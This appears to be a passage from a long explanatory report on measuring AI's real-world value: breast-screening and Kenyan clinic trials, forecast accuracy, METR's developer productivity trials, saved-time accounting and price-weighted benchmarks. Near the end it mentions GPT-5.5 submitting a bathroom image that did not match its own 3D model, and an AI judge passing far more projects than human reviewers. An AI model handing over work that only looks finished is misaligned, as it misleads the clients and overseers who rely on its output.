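The two groups should have had similar numbers of cancers, because the researchers assigned the women at random. But the AI group had 65 more, since screening with AI support found 76 more and only 11 fewer came to light in the following two years. Chance may explain some of the gap. The rest must be cancers that the standard group also had but that nobody found within those two years. Some would have appeared at a later screening or caused symptoms later, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads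 to unnecessary treatment. Finding either kind raises sensitivity by the same amount.

The AI probably helped radiologists find a mixture of dangerous cancers and fairly harmless ones. Hernström and colleagues found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group and 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. There was no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, the most common kind of in situ cancer, and about half of the extra cases were of the highest grade. The AI group also had more triple-negative cancers, which have a poor prognosis (16 against 6). However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the slowest-growing grade.

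The results depended on how radiologists used the system as well as on its accuracy. Radiologists were supposed to recall women in the top 1% or so of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women, so false positives barely rose. In two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, researchers used AI mostly to send high-scoring cases to further review, and detection rose by only 4–5%, compared with 29% in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the software and how it fitted into the radiologists' work may explain the difference.

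Deaths were not the endpoint of MASAI, so we can't work out from its results how many lives were saved, even though earlier randomised trials have shown that mammography itself reduces deaths from breast cancer.

### A second pair of eyes in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat everything from colds to high blood pressure, usually without a senior colleague to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the consultation. A green light means no concern, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

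Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool, AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which visits had involved AI, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, clinicians would avoid about 22,000 diagnostic errors and 29,000 treatment errors.

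In the first month with the same model, treatment errors fell by only 4%, with a confidence interval that included zero, because clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors roughly tripled.

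The main reason to be careful with these numbers is that the physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write down what is missing, so a clinician who always asked about allergies but seldom recorded the answer would appear to improve. Errors in history-taking, where this could easily happen, fell the most, by 32%. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error, scoring 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the raters were blinded, this disagreement would usually hide a real difference rather than create one. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

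Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those treated with AI support, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no recorded answer.

### The randomised trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested nearly the same tool with a patient outcome as the main result. The team included three people from Penda who had co-written the 2025 study. They randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They used a cluster-randomised design, assigning clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician who learnt from the tool with one patient could apply that knowledge to later patients seen without it.

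The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which had been in the AI group, and a panel of six family physicians judged each case.

The physicians also reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, an appropriate treatment plan and a comprehensive note. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

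The raw figures show slightly more failures with AI, eight more than in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 is below 1, which means that failure was less likely with AI. When failures are this rare, that ratio is close to a 23% reduction in risk. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), which carried a report by the broadcaster NPR, told readers of "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. Readers would not guess from this that the AI group had more failures.

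### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

This can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics that have different failure rates. Here is an invented example with two clinics and 4,000 patients in each group:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic 2 | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) |
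| Both clinics | 98 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

In an example of Simpson's paradox, patients do better with AI in both clinics, but the AI group does worse overall because most of its patients went to the clinic where failures are common.

The Kenyan trial had an imbalance of this kind. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. Random assignment can leave such imbalances when only 103 clinicians are spread over 16 clinics. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and its estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. The uneven spread of patients is therefore a likely reason for the reversal, although clinicians' own failure rates also affect the adjusted figure.

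The adjusted figure is the better estimate, since it compares like with like. It is still compatible with no benefit at all.

### What the trial could detect

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a very large effect for a tool that only gives advice. A trial with the same chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would need more than four times as many patients.

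Their model estimates five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. GPT-4o cost $0.04 per patient, or about $8 for each failure avoided if the estimate of five is right, but the trial was too small to tell whether it is. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still, with 17 patients affected in the control group and 14 in the AI group. The researchers say that detecting modest differences in these would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told NPR it would take about 139,000.

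Agweyu and colleagues attribute the result partly to the many things besides clinic care that affect recovery, and partly to the trial having been designed to detect a larger effect. Another likely reason is that many patients would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, a co-author quoted in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, said that many conditions in primary care are "self-limiting", so even much better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. For example, a cold clears up within two weeks even if a clinician wrongly prescribes an antibiotic.

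Other explanations are also possible. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20% of 1,000 visits with red alerts, although the physicians rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement. Clinicians in the two groups also worked in the same buildings and may have shared what they learnt.

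Antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group (interval $0.04 to $0.25), a saving almost four times the cost of running the model. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

### When an error rate can stand in for health

Trials often can't run long enough or enrol enough patients to measure an effect on deaths, so researchers measure something that happens earlier, called an intermediate endpoint. Examples include cancer detection, interval cancers and errors in clinical notes, some of which are much closer to patients' health than others.

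An error rate is a fair stand-in for health if avoiding an error usually changes what happens to the patient, but in Kenya it mostly didn't. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that about 57% of visits without AI contained a treatment error, but only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better after eight days. Suppose one treatment error in 50 leads to a treatment failure. AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, so it would prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000. That would reduce treatment failures by 7%, from 20 per 1,000 to 18.6, and a trial of 9,000 patients would almost certainly miss the difference.

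An error rate would track health better if researchers counted only errors that could do serious harm, such as missing a case of meningitis. But those errors are rare, so a trial would again need a large sample to measure them.

It also matters whether the tool can change the measure without changing the patient's care. Measures based on notes are vulnerable to this, as the unrecorded allergies show. Interval cancers are much less vulnerable, because they are usually found when a woman develops symptoms, whatever result the AI gave for her mammogram. Cancer detection falls in between, because an extra diagnosis leads to treatment but may be one the woman never needed.

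An intermediate endpoint is more credible when there is evidence that changing it changes the outcome. Breast screening has such evidence, since women invited to mammography in randomised trials were less likely to die of breast cancer. But those trials compared screening with no screening. The additional cancers that AI helps to find may be smaller or slower-growing than average, so finding them may save fewer lives per cancer. Multiplying MASAI's 76 extra cancers by the average benefit of detecting one would therefore probably overestimate the benefit.

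A patient outcome can also be a poor stand-in for health if researchers measure it too soon. Vyonne Njeri, one of Penda's clinical officers, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult told her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If Njeri had missed it, the cold would most likely have cleared up and the trial might well have recorded a success. The same problem arises with high blood pressure, which does its damage over decades. In such cases, whether the clinician made the right diagnosis is a better guide to the patient's future health than how the patient feels after 14 days. The trial found no improvement in diagnosing high blood pressure either. Clinicians newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of eligible patients in the AI group and 5.5% of the others.

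### The lives saved by better weather forecasts

Researchers can't run a randomised trial of national weather forecasts, because everyone sees the same ones. But economists can use chance errors in the forecasts as a natural experiment. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) did this to estimate how many lives more accurate temperature forecasts would save in the United States.

More accurate forecasts save lives only if forecasts that are too mild cause more deaths than forecasts that are too extreme prevent. Suppose the temperature reaches 38°C. If the forecast was 36°C, some people take too few precautions and die. If it was 40°C, people might take extra precautions, and fewer might die than with a perfect forecast. If the two effects were the same size, accuracy would make no difference to the number of deaths.

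Shrader and colleagues express this as a condition on the curve that relates the risk of death to the forecast error. For small errors, the average risk on days with a given temperature is approximately

risk with a perfect forecast + ½ × *c* × (variance of the forecast errors)

Here *c* is the curvature of the relationship. If it is positive, the curve bends upwards and reducing the errors saves lives. If it is zero, the errors cancel out. The extra risk is proportional to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so halving the typical error removes three quarters of that risk.

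To measure the curve, the researchers combined records of every death in the continental US from April 2005 to July 2017 with the National Weather Service's next-day forecasts. They compared days with similar actual temperatures but different forecast errors, controlling for county, time of year, date and rainfall. To test whether the errors cancelled out, they estimated separate slopes for forecasts that were too high and too low. They also summed the effects over six days so that they didn't count a death as avoidable if the forecast had only shifted it by a day or two.

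Forecasts that were too mild led to more deaths, but forecasts that were too extreme did not lead to fewer, so the errors did not cancel out. Electricity use and how people spent their time also changed with the forecast, which supports the idea that people act on it.

Shrader and colleagues estimate that cutting the standard deviation of forecast errors by 50% would save 2,200 lives a year. That would be an ambitious improvement, since the typical error fell by only about a fifth over the twelve years of the study, from 1.37°C to 1.08°C. The benefit was greatest in extreme heat, so removing one degree of error from heatwave forecasts would save more lives than removing it from forecasts for mild spring days, even if average accuracy improved equally.

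They value the 50% improvement at $2.1 billion a year, about a tenth of the value they place on the 2,200 lives. The $2.1 billion is what people would be willing to pay for the improvement after allowing for the cost of responding to forecasts, such as running the air conditioning or cancelling a day's work. Over the rest of the century, the improvement is worth $112 billion in present value, including $22 billion that arises because climate change will make very hot days more common.

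Shrader and colleagues compared this value with the National Weather Service's budget of about $1 billion a year and concluded that better forecasts deserve more money. The annual benefit, $2.1 billion, is about twice the budget. But the budget pays for existing forecasts, and the benefit should be compared with the cost of making them 50% more accurate, which could be higher or lower than $2.1 billion a year. The benefit also counts only avoided deaths, so it leaves out any gains to farmers, airlines or builders.

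The estimate assumes that forecast errors are effectively random after accounting for place, season and actual temperature. It is also sensitive to the details of the method. The March 2022 draft of *Fatal Errors* put the benefit of the same improvement at 1,700 lives a year, 500 fewer than the 2023 version. In 2026 Shrader and another group of colleagues replaced the hypothetical 50% improvement with professional forecasters' expectations of how much accuracy will improve. According to Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), they found that improvements in US forecasts could prevent thousands of heat-related deaths.

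## How can saved time be measured?

Wagstaff's list of things worth measuring also includes time. Time saved is the difference between how long people take with a system and how long the same work, done to the same standard, would have taken them without it. If *T*₁ is the average time with the system and *T*₀ the average time without it,

time saved = 1 − *T*₁/*T*₀

If a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand and 45 with help, the saving is 25%. Some studies instead give a speed-up, the time without help divided by the time with it (*T*₀/*T*₁), which is 1.33 here. Large speed-ups can differ a lot while saving nearly the same share of time. Doubling a speed-up from 2 to 4 raises the saving from 50% to 75%, but doubling it from 10 to 20 raises the saving only from 90% to 95%.

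Nobody can do the same task for the first time twice, so researchers can observe how long it takes with the system or without it, but not both. They have to estimate the other time, and the most reliable way is to assign tasks at random to be done with or without the system.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of this kind with 16 software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code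 editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each and recorded how long they took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

The tasks had to exist before the coin flip because AI can inflate other measures of output. The developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. A study that counted lines would probably have reported a large gain, although some of the extra code may have been useful.

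The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a two-hour task would take about 23 minutes longer. Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

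The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take long, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about how much the tool helped, so asking people how much time a system saves them may give a misleading answer even when they know their work well.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they were more familiar with. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five, including these, but the trial was too small to test them separately.

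The 19% figure comes from experts working on code they knew well, using tools available between February and June 2025. It does not show how much time current tools save, and Becker and colleagues warned that later systems might speed up the same developers.

### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A negative number means that tasks took less time with AI:

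| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals include zero. METR also distrusts the estimates because the trial probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks, and one said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

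A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 80 of them and 90% on the other 20, so it cuts the total from 200 hours to 156, a saving of 22%. If the developer withholds those 20 tasks, the trial measures a saving of only 5%.

Some developers also ran AI agents, programs that carry out a task with little supervision, and worked on something else while they waited. This makes timing each task separately unreliable. Someone who supervises three agents for an hour and records an hour for each task appears to have worked for three hours. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these estimates suggest, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

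### Estimates for newer tools

One way around the problem is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

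This design holds quality fixed because it measures the time to reach the same result. But it covers a single task and compares two AI models with each other. The 1.8 doesn't measure how long people would have taken without AI, so it is not an update of the 19% figure.

A forum post, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* (2026), argues that nobody is likely to repeat the 2025 measurement now that AI is so common in software work. Another, *We need to get serious about uplift studies* (2026), proposes estimating how long a set of tasks would take an unaided person and then timing people who use the latest AI, which it estimates would cost about $10,000 for each new model. Nobody would have to work without AI, but the measured saving would depend on the estimate of unaided time. If a task estimated at 80 hours would really take 40, the study would report twice the real speed-up.

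### The stopwatch and the ledger

Timing a task accurately can still miss time lost afterwards. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts two ways of measuring saved time. On the stopwatch view, the measurement ends when someone hands over the work. On the ledger view, time saved also depends on the errors in that work and the time somebody will later spend dealing with them. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once and saved 44 seconds, but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

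Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst saved 28 minutes more, but the client received two wrong figures.

Lijo calls errors that survive in the finished work escaped defects. To count them, an independent checker examines work done with and without AI, without knowing which is which. If AI saves time but lets more errors through, the two results can be combined into a break-even defect cost:

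break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra escaped defects per task

Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, so it is worth using if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes (ten hours) to deal with. A wrong colour on a slide takes far less time than that, but a wrong figure in a contract might take far more. This is the same kind of calculation as the clinic's choice between Model A and Model B, and again researchers don't have to set a price.

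Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and gave the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. The saving of 6.8 minutes came with 13.9 extra wrong answers per 100 consultants, so the break-even time is about 49 minutes per extra wrong answer. GPT-4 saved time overall only if catching and fixing a wrong answer took less than that. For comparison, the whole task took consultants without AI about 38 minutes.

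The calculation requires an error rate for finished work, which few studies report. METR's 2025 trial did not have one. The nearest substitute in its data is the time developers spent revising their code after review, which was 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without. The difference is not statistically significant.

### Which average?

Lijo also reanalysed METR's public data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how it is measured. METR's 19% averages the proportional change across tasks, so doubling the time on one task cancels out halving it on another. The 24% compares the total hours spent.

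Suppose three tasks would each take 60 minutes without AI, and take 30, 60 and 120 minutes with it. On METR's measure, AI makes no difference, but the total time rises 17%, from 180 minutes to 210. Times in the METR trial were also more spread out with AI than without it, which is why the increase in total time is higher than the figure from METR's measure. METR's measure suits someone who wants to know what happens on a typical task, and total time suits a manager who pays by the hour.

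The method used to calculate the uncertainty matters too, because there were only 16 developers. Lijo used one designed for small groups, and the interval for the 19% figure widened slightly, to between −0.2% and 41.6%, which just includes zero. Lijo estimates that a trial with similarly variable data would need about 1,350 tasks to detect a 10% change reliably.

An average also doesn't show how often AI helped. Developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculated that, given the data, AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

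### How review limits the speed-up

If a person has to check everything an AI system produces, the time spent checking limits the total saving, however fast the system is. Lijo's example is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt. GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast as the expert. But generating and reviewing the draft takes 113.5 minutes, so the expert can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as before, even if every draft is perfect.

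The speed-up is much smaller if the expert has to redo bad drafts. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's own 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes about 360 minutes, and the speed-up is 1.12. The time saved is therefore between 11% and 72%, depending on how much work it takes to fix a draft that isn't good enough, which GDPval doesn't measure.

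A better model's drafts would need fewer corrections, which would bring the speed-up closer to 3.6. Producing drafts instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7. For a larger speed-up, the expert would have to review faster or skip some reviews. The 109 minutes is how long graders took for their reviews, and someone reviewing work for their own use might be quicker or slower.

Automatic tests can replace some but not all reviews. According to *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of METR's research notes, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

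Whether to skip a review depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 600 minutes, checking is worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27/600). Reviewers have to measure the error rate first. By a standard rule of thumb, they need about 67 drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%.

Lijo had an AI model check company figures in AI-written briefs to test what happens when a reviewer is given the wrong error rate. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When told the true rate, the reviewer caught every wrong figure. When told that only 3% of briefs contained an error, it made no checks in 29 of 40 briefs and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the 40. At the time values set in the experiment, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of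 later work. The experiment used one AI model and is weak evidence of how people would behave, but a person who trusted the drafts too much would also save checking time and cause more work later.

Lijo's mathematical model of checking also suggests that a better AI system may save time without improving the finished work. A sensible worker keeps checking until another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. The chance that an error remains at that point depends on how quickly the worker finds errors and how much time they take to fix or deal with later, not on how often the AI is wrong. In Lijo's example, errors take five minutes to find on average, ten to fix and 600 to deal with if they escape. About 0.85% of finished tasks then contain an error whether the AI is wrong 30% of the time or 3%, but the worker's checking time falls from about 18 minutes to about 6. Once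 the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85%, the worker should stop checking, and further improvements in the AI reduce the errors in finished work. These results assume that workers know the true error rate, and nobody has tested them on people.

### What workers report

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and cover many more jobs. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Northeastern University survey that included 20,275 American workers, carried out from June to August 2026. A third of the workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Most workers (55%) did not use AI regularly.

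Savings also varied widely between industries. In information and technology, 74% of workers reported saving at least an hour a week, compared with 20% in hospitality and service jobs. An average across all workers would therefore be a poor estimate for many of them.

The total depends heavily on the answers of the 9%, which the survey did not check against any record. If these workers overestimate as METR's developers did, the true total could be much lower. The respondents also came from an online panel, not a random sample. The researchers weighted the answers to match the US population on characteristics such as age and education, but people who join online panels may use AI more than others of the same age and education.

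METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

These answers can both be right, because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. AI made the task ten times faster, but it didn't save nine hours, because the researcher would never have built the chart without it. The gain is the value of the chart minus the hour of work. Counts of output need the same correction. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under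 standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers became more than twice as productive.

METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could inspect published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic.

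### What is saved time worth if nobody uses it?

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared reports of saved time from workers in Denmark with official records of their pay and hours. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in late 2023 and 2024, in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time on average. The researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and their confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than 1%.

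The study covers older chatbots, so the 3% is probably out of date. But it shows that workers can notice a time saving even when their pay and hours don't change. In a 37-hour week, 3% is 67 minutes, or about 13 minutes a day. Workers might use this time to do other tasks, do the same tasks more carefully, or take a longer coffee break. Pay and hours would stay the same in each case, but the employer would gain only from the first two.

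Companies often value saved time by multiplying the hours by the hourly wage. If 1,000 employees each save an hour a week and cost $50 an hour, the result is $50,000 a week. But the company still pays the same wages. It gains $50,000 only if the employees use the time for work worth $50 an hour, or if it cuts the hours it pays for. If they spend half of the time on work worth $30 an hour and do no extra work in the other half, the company gains $15,000. The other half may still benefit the employees by reducing pressure at work, but that benefit should be counted separately.

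Freed time is also worth less when the next step in the process already has a backlog. Finishing a code change a day early doesn't bring the release forward if the change then waits a week for review. Sweden is short of breast radiologists, so they could put almost any time that AI freed to good use.

Some employers seem to be filling the saved time with more work. In the Northeastern survey, 66% of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI also said their employer had expected more work from them since it became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people used it. This is a correlation, and it may arise because demanding employers adopt AI sooner. The survey also doesn't show whether the extra work was valuable.

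A study could settle much of this question by tracking what happens to saved time after the task ends. It would record the hours people were paid for, the work they completed, the time customers or patients waited, and the number of errors that had to be corrected later. If none of these changed, the saved time would be worth only what the workers gained from it.

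## Does counting in dollars make different domains comparable?

Percentage points don't work as a common unit because errors do more harm in some domains than in others. Hours have a similar problem, since an hour of a surgeon's time and an hour of a receptionist's are worth different amounts to a hospital. Money seems to avoid this problem. Accountants routinely add savings on postage to savings on equipment.

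There are two main ways to make different domains comparable. Some benchmark designers collect work that clients have paid for and score models by its price or by how long it took. Government departments put a price on health and lives so they can compare a safer road with a new cancer drug.

### Benchmarks built from paid work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, a site where clients hire people for online work. They include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data visualisations. The freelancers reported charging $143,991 and working more than 6,000 hours in total. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer and produces its own version.

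Three reviewers then compare the two versions and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the finished job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. "Dollars earned" is the total that the freelancers charged for those projects. An agent that completes a $200 logo and a $900 animation is credited with $1,100, although nobody pays it.

The reviewers agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two reviewers who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every project that reviewers had marked as a success, which is a better safeguard than a high agreement rate.

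Weighting by price can reverse a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has four logos worth $100 each and one set of architectural drawings worth $2,000. Model A completes only the logos, and Model B completes only the drawings. A has the higher automation rate, 80% compared with 20%, but B earns $2,000 and A earns $400.

This happened in the first results of the Remote Labor Index. The numbers of projects and average prices below are calculated from the published rates and earnings:

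| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Average price of those projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | $287 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | $172 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | $256 |
| GPT-5 (command line) | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | $105 |

Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5 but earned $322 less. Every agent's share of the projects was larger than its share of the money, because the projects it completed paid less than the average of about $600. Manus, for example, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money.

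The agents completed so few projects that a single one can decide their ranking. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, but the most expensive cost over $10,000. An agent that completed only that one would have an automation rate of 0.4% but would have earned about 7% of the money, four times the dollars that the six agents' average rate would suggest. Dollars earned is therefore a noisier score than the automation rate, and it weights projects differently.

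Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage fall in the total cost of completing all 240 projects if a client always uses the cheapest method that works. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent can do only the first, for $10. The total falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, instead defines cost savings as the average percentage saved per project. In the same example, that is the average of 90%, 0% and 0%, or 30%. Both measures are based on dollar costs, but cost savings is about three times autoflation here because it gives every project the same weight, while autoflation gives every dollar the same weight.

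### How fast the scores have risen

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, but US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by the Center for AI Safety, which co-runs the benchmark, now gives the figure as 15.8%. By November the top score was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

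Some of the early rise came from better testing conditions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it accepted one or the budget ran out. The spending limit had risen from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

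The automation rate does not count this spending. If an agent uses its whole $150 on a project that a freelancer would do for $200, the client saves $50, minus the value of the time spent checking the work. On a $100 project, the client loses money. Autoflation includes the cost of running the agent, so it is closer to what a client would want to know.

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge. It calibrated the judge on older models and applied it to two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human reviewers passed 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not match its own 3D model, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right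 order, but any estimate of the money saved based on its pass rates would have been two to three times too high.

### Other ways of using price and length

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark (2025) has 1,488 freelance software tasks with total payments of $1 million, and its headline score is how much of that money a model could have earned. More than half of the money belongs to tasks where the model only has to choose the best of several proposals that people wrote. A model can therefore earn thousands of dollars by choosing a proposal, although the freelancer who received that money had to write working code.

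OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, chosen from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, and other experts compare a model's work with a professional's and say which they prefer or call it a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, for a combined score of 74%. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, Claude Opus 4.6 did substantially better than a close relative of GPT-5.2 Pro, so the best models at the time may have been able to score above 74%.

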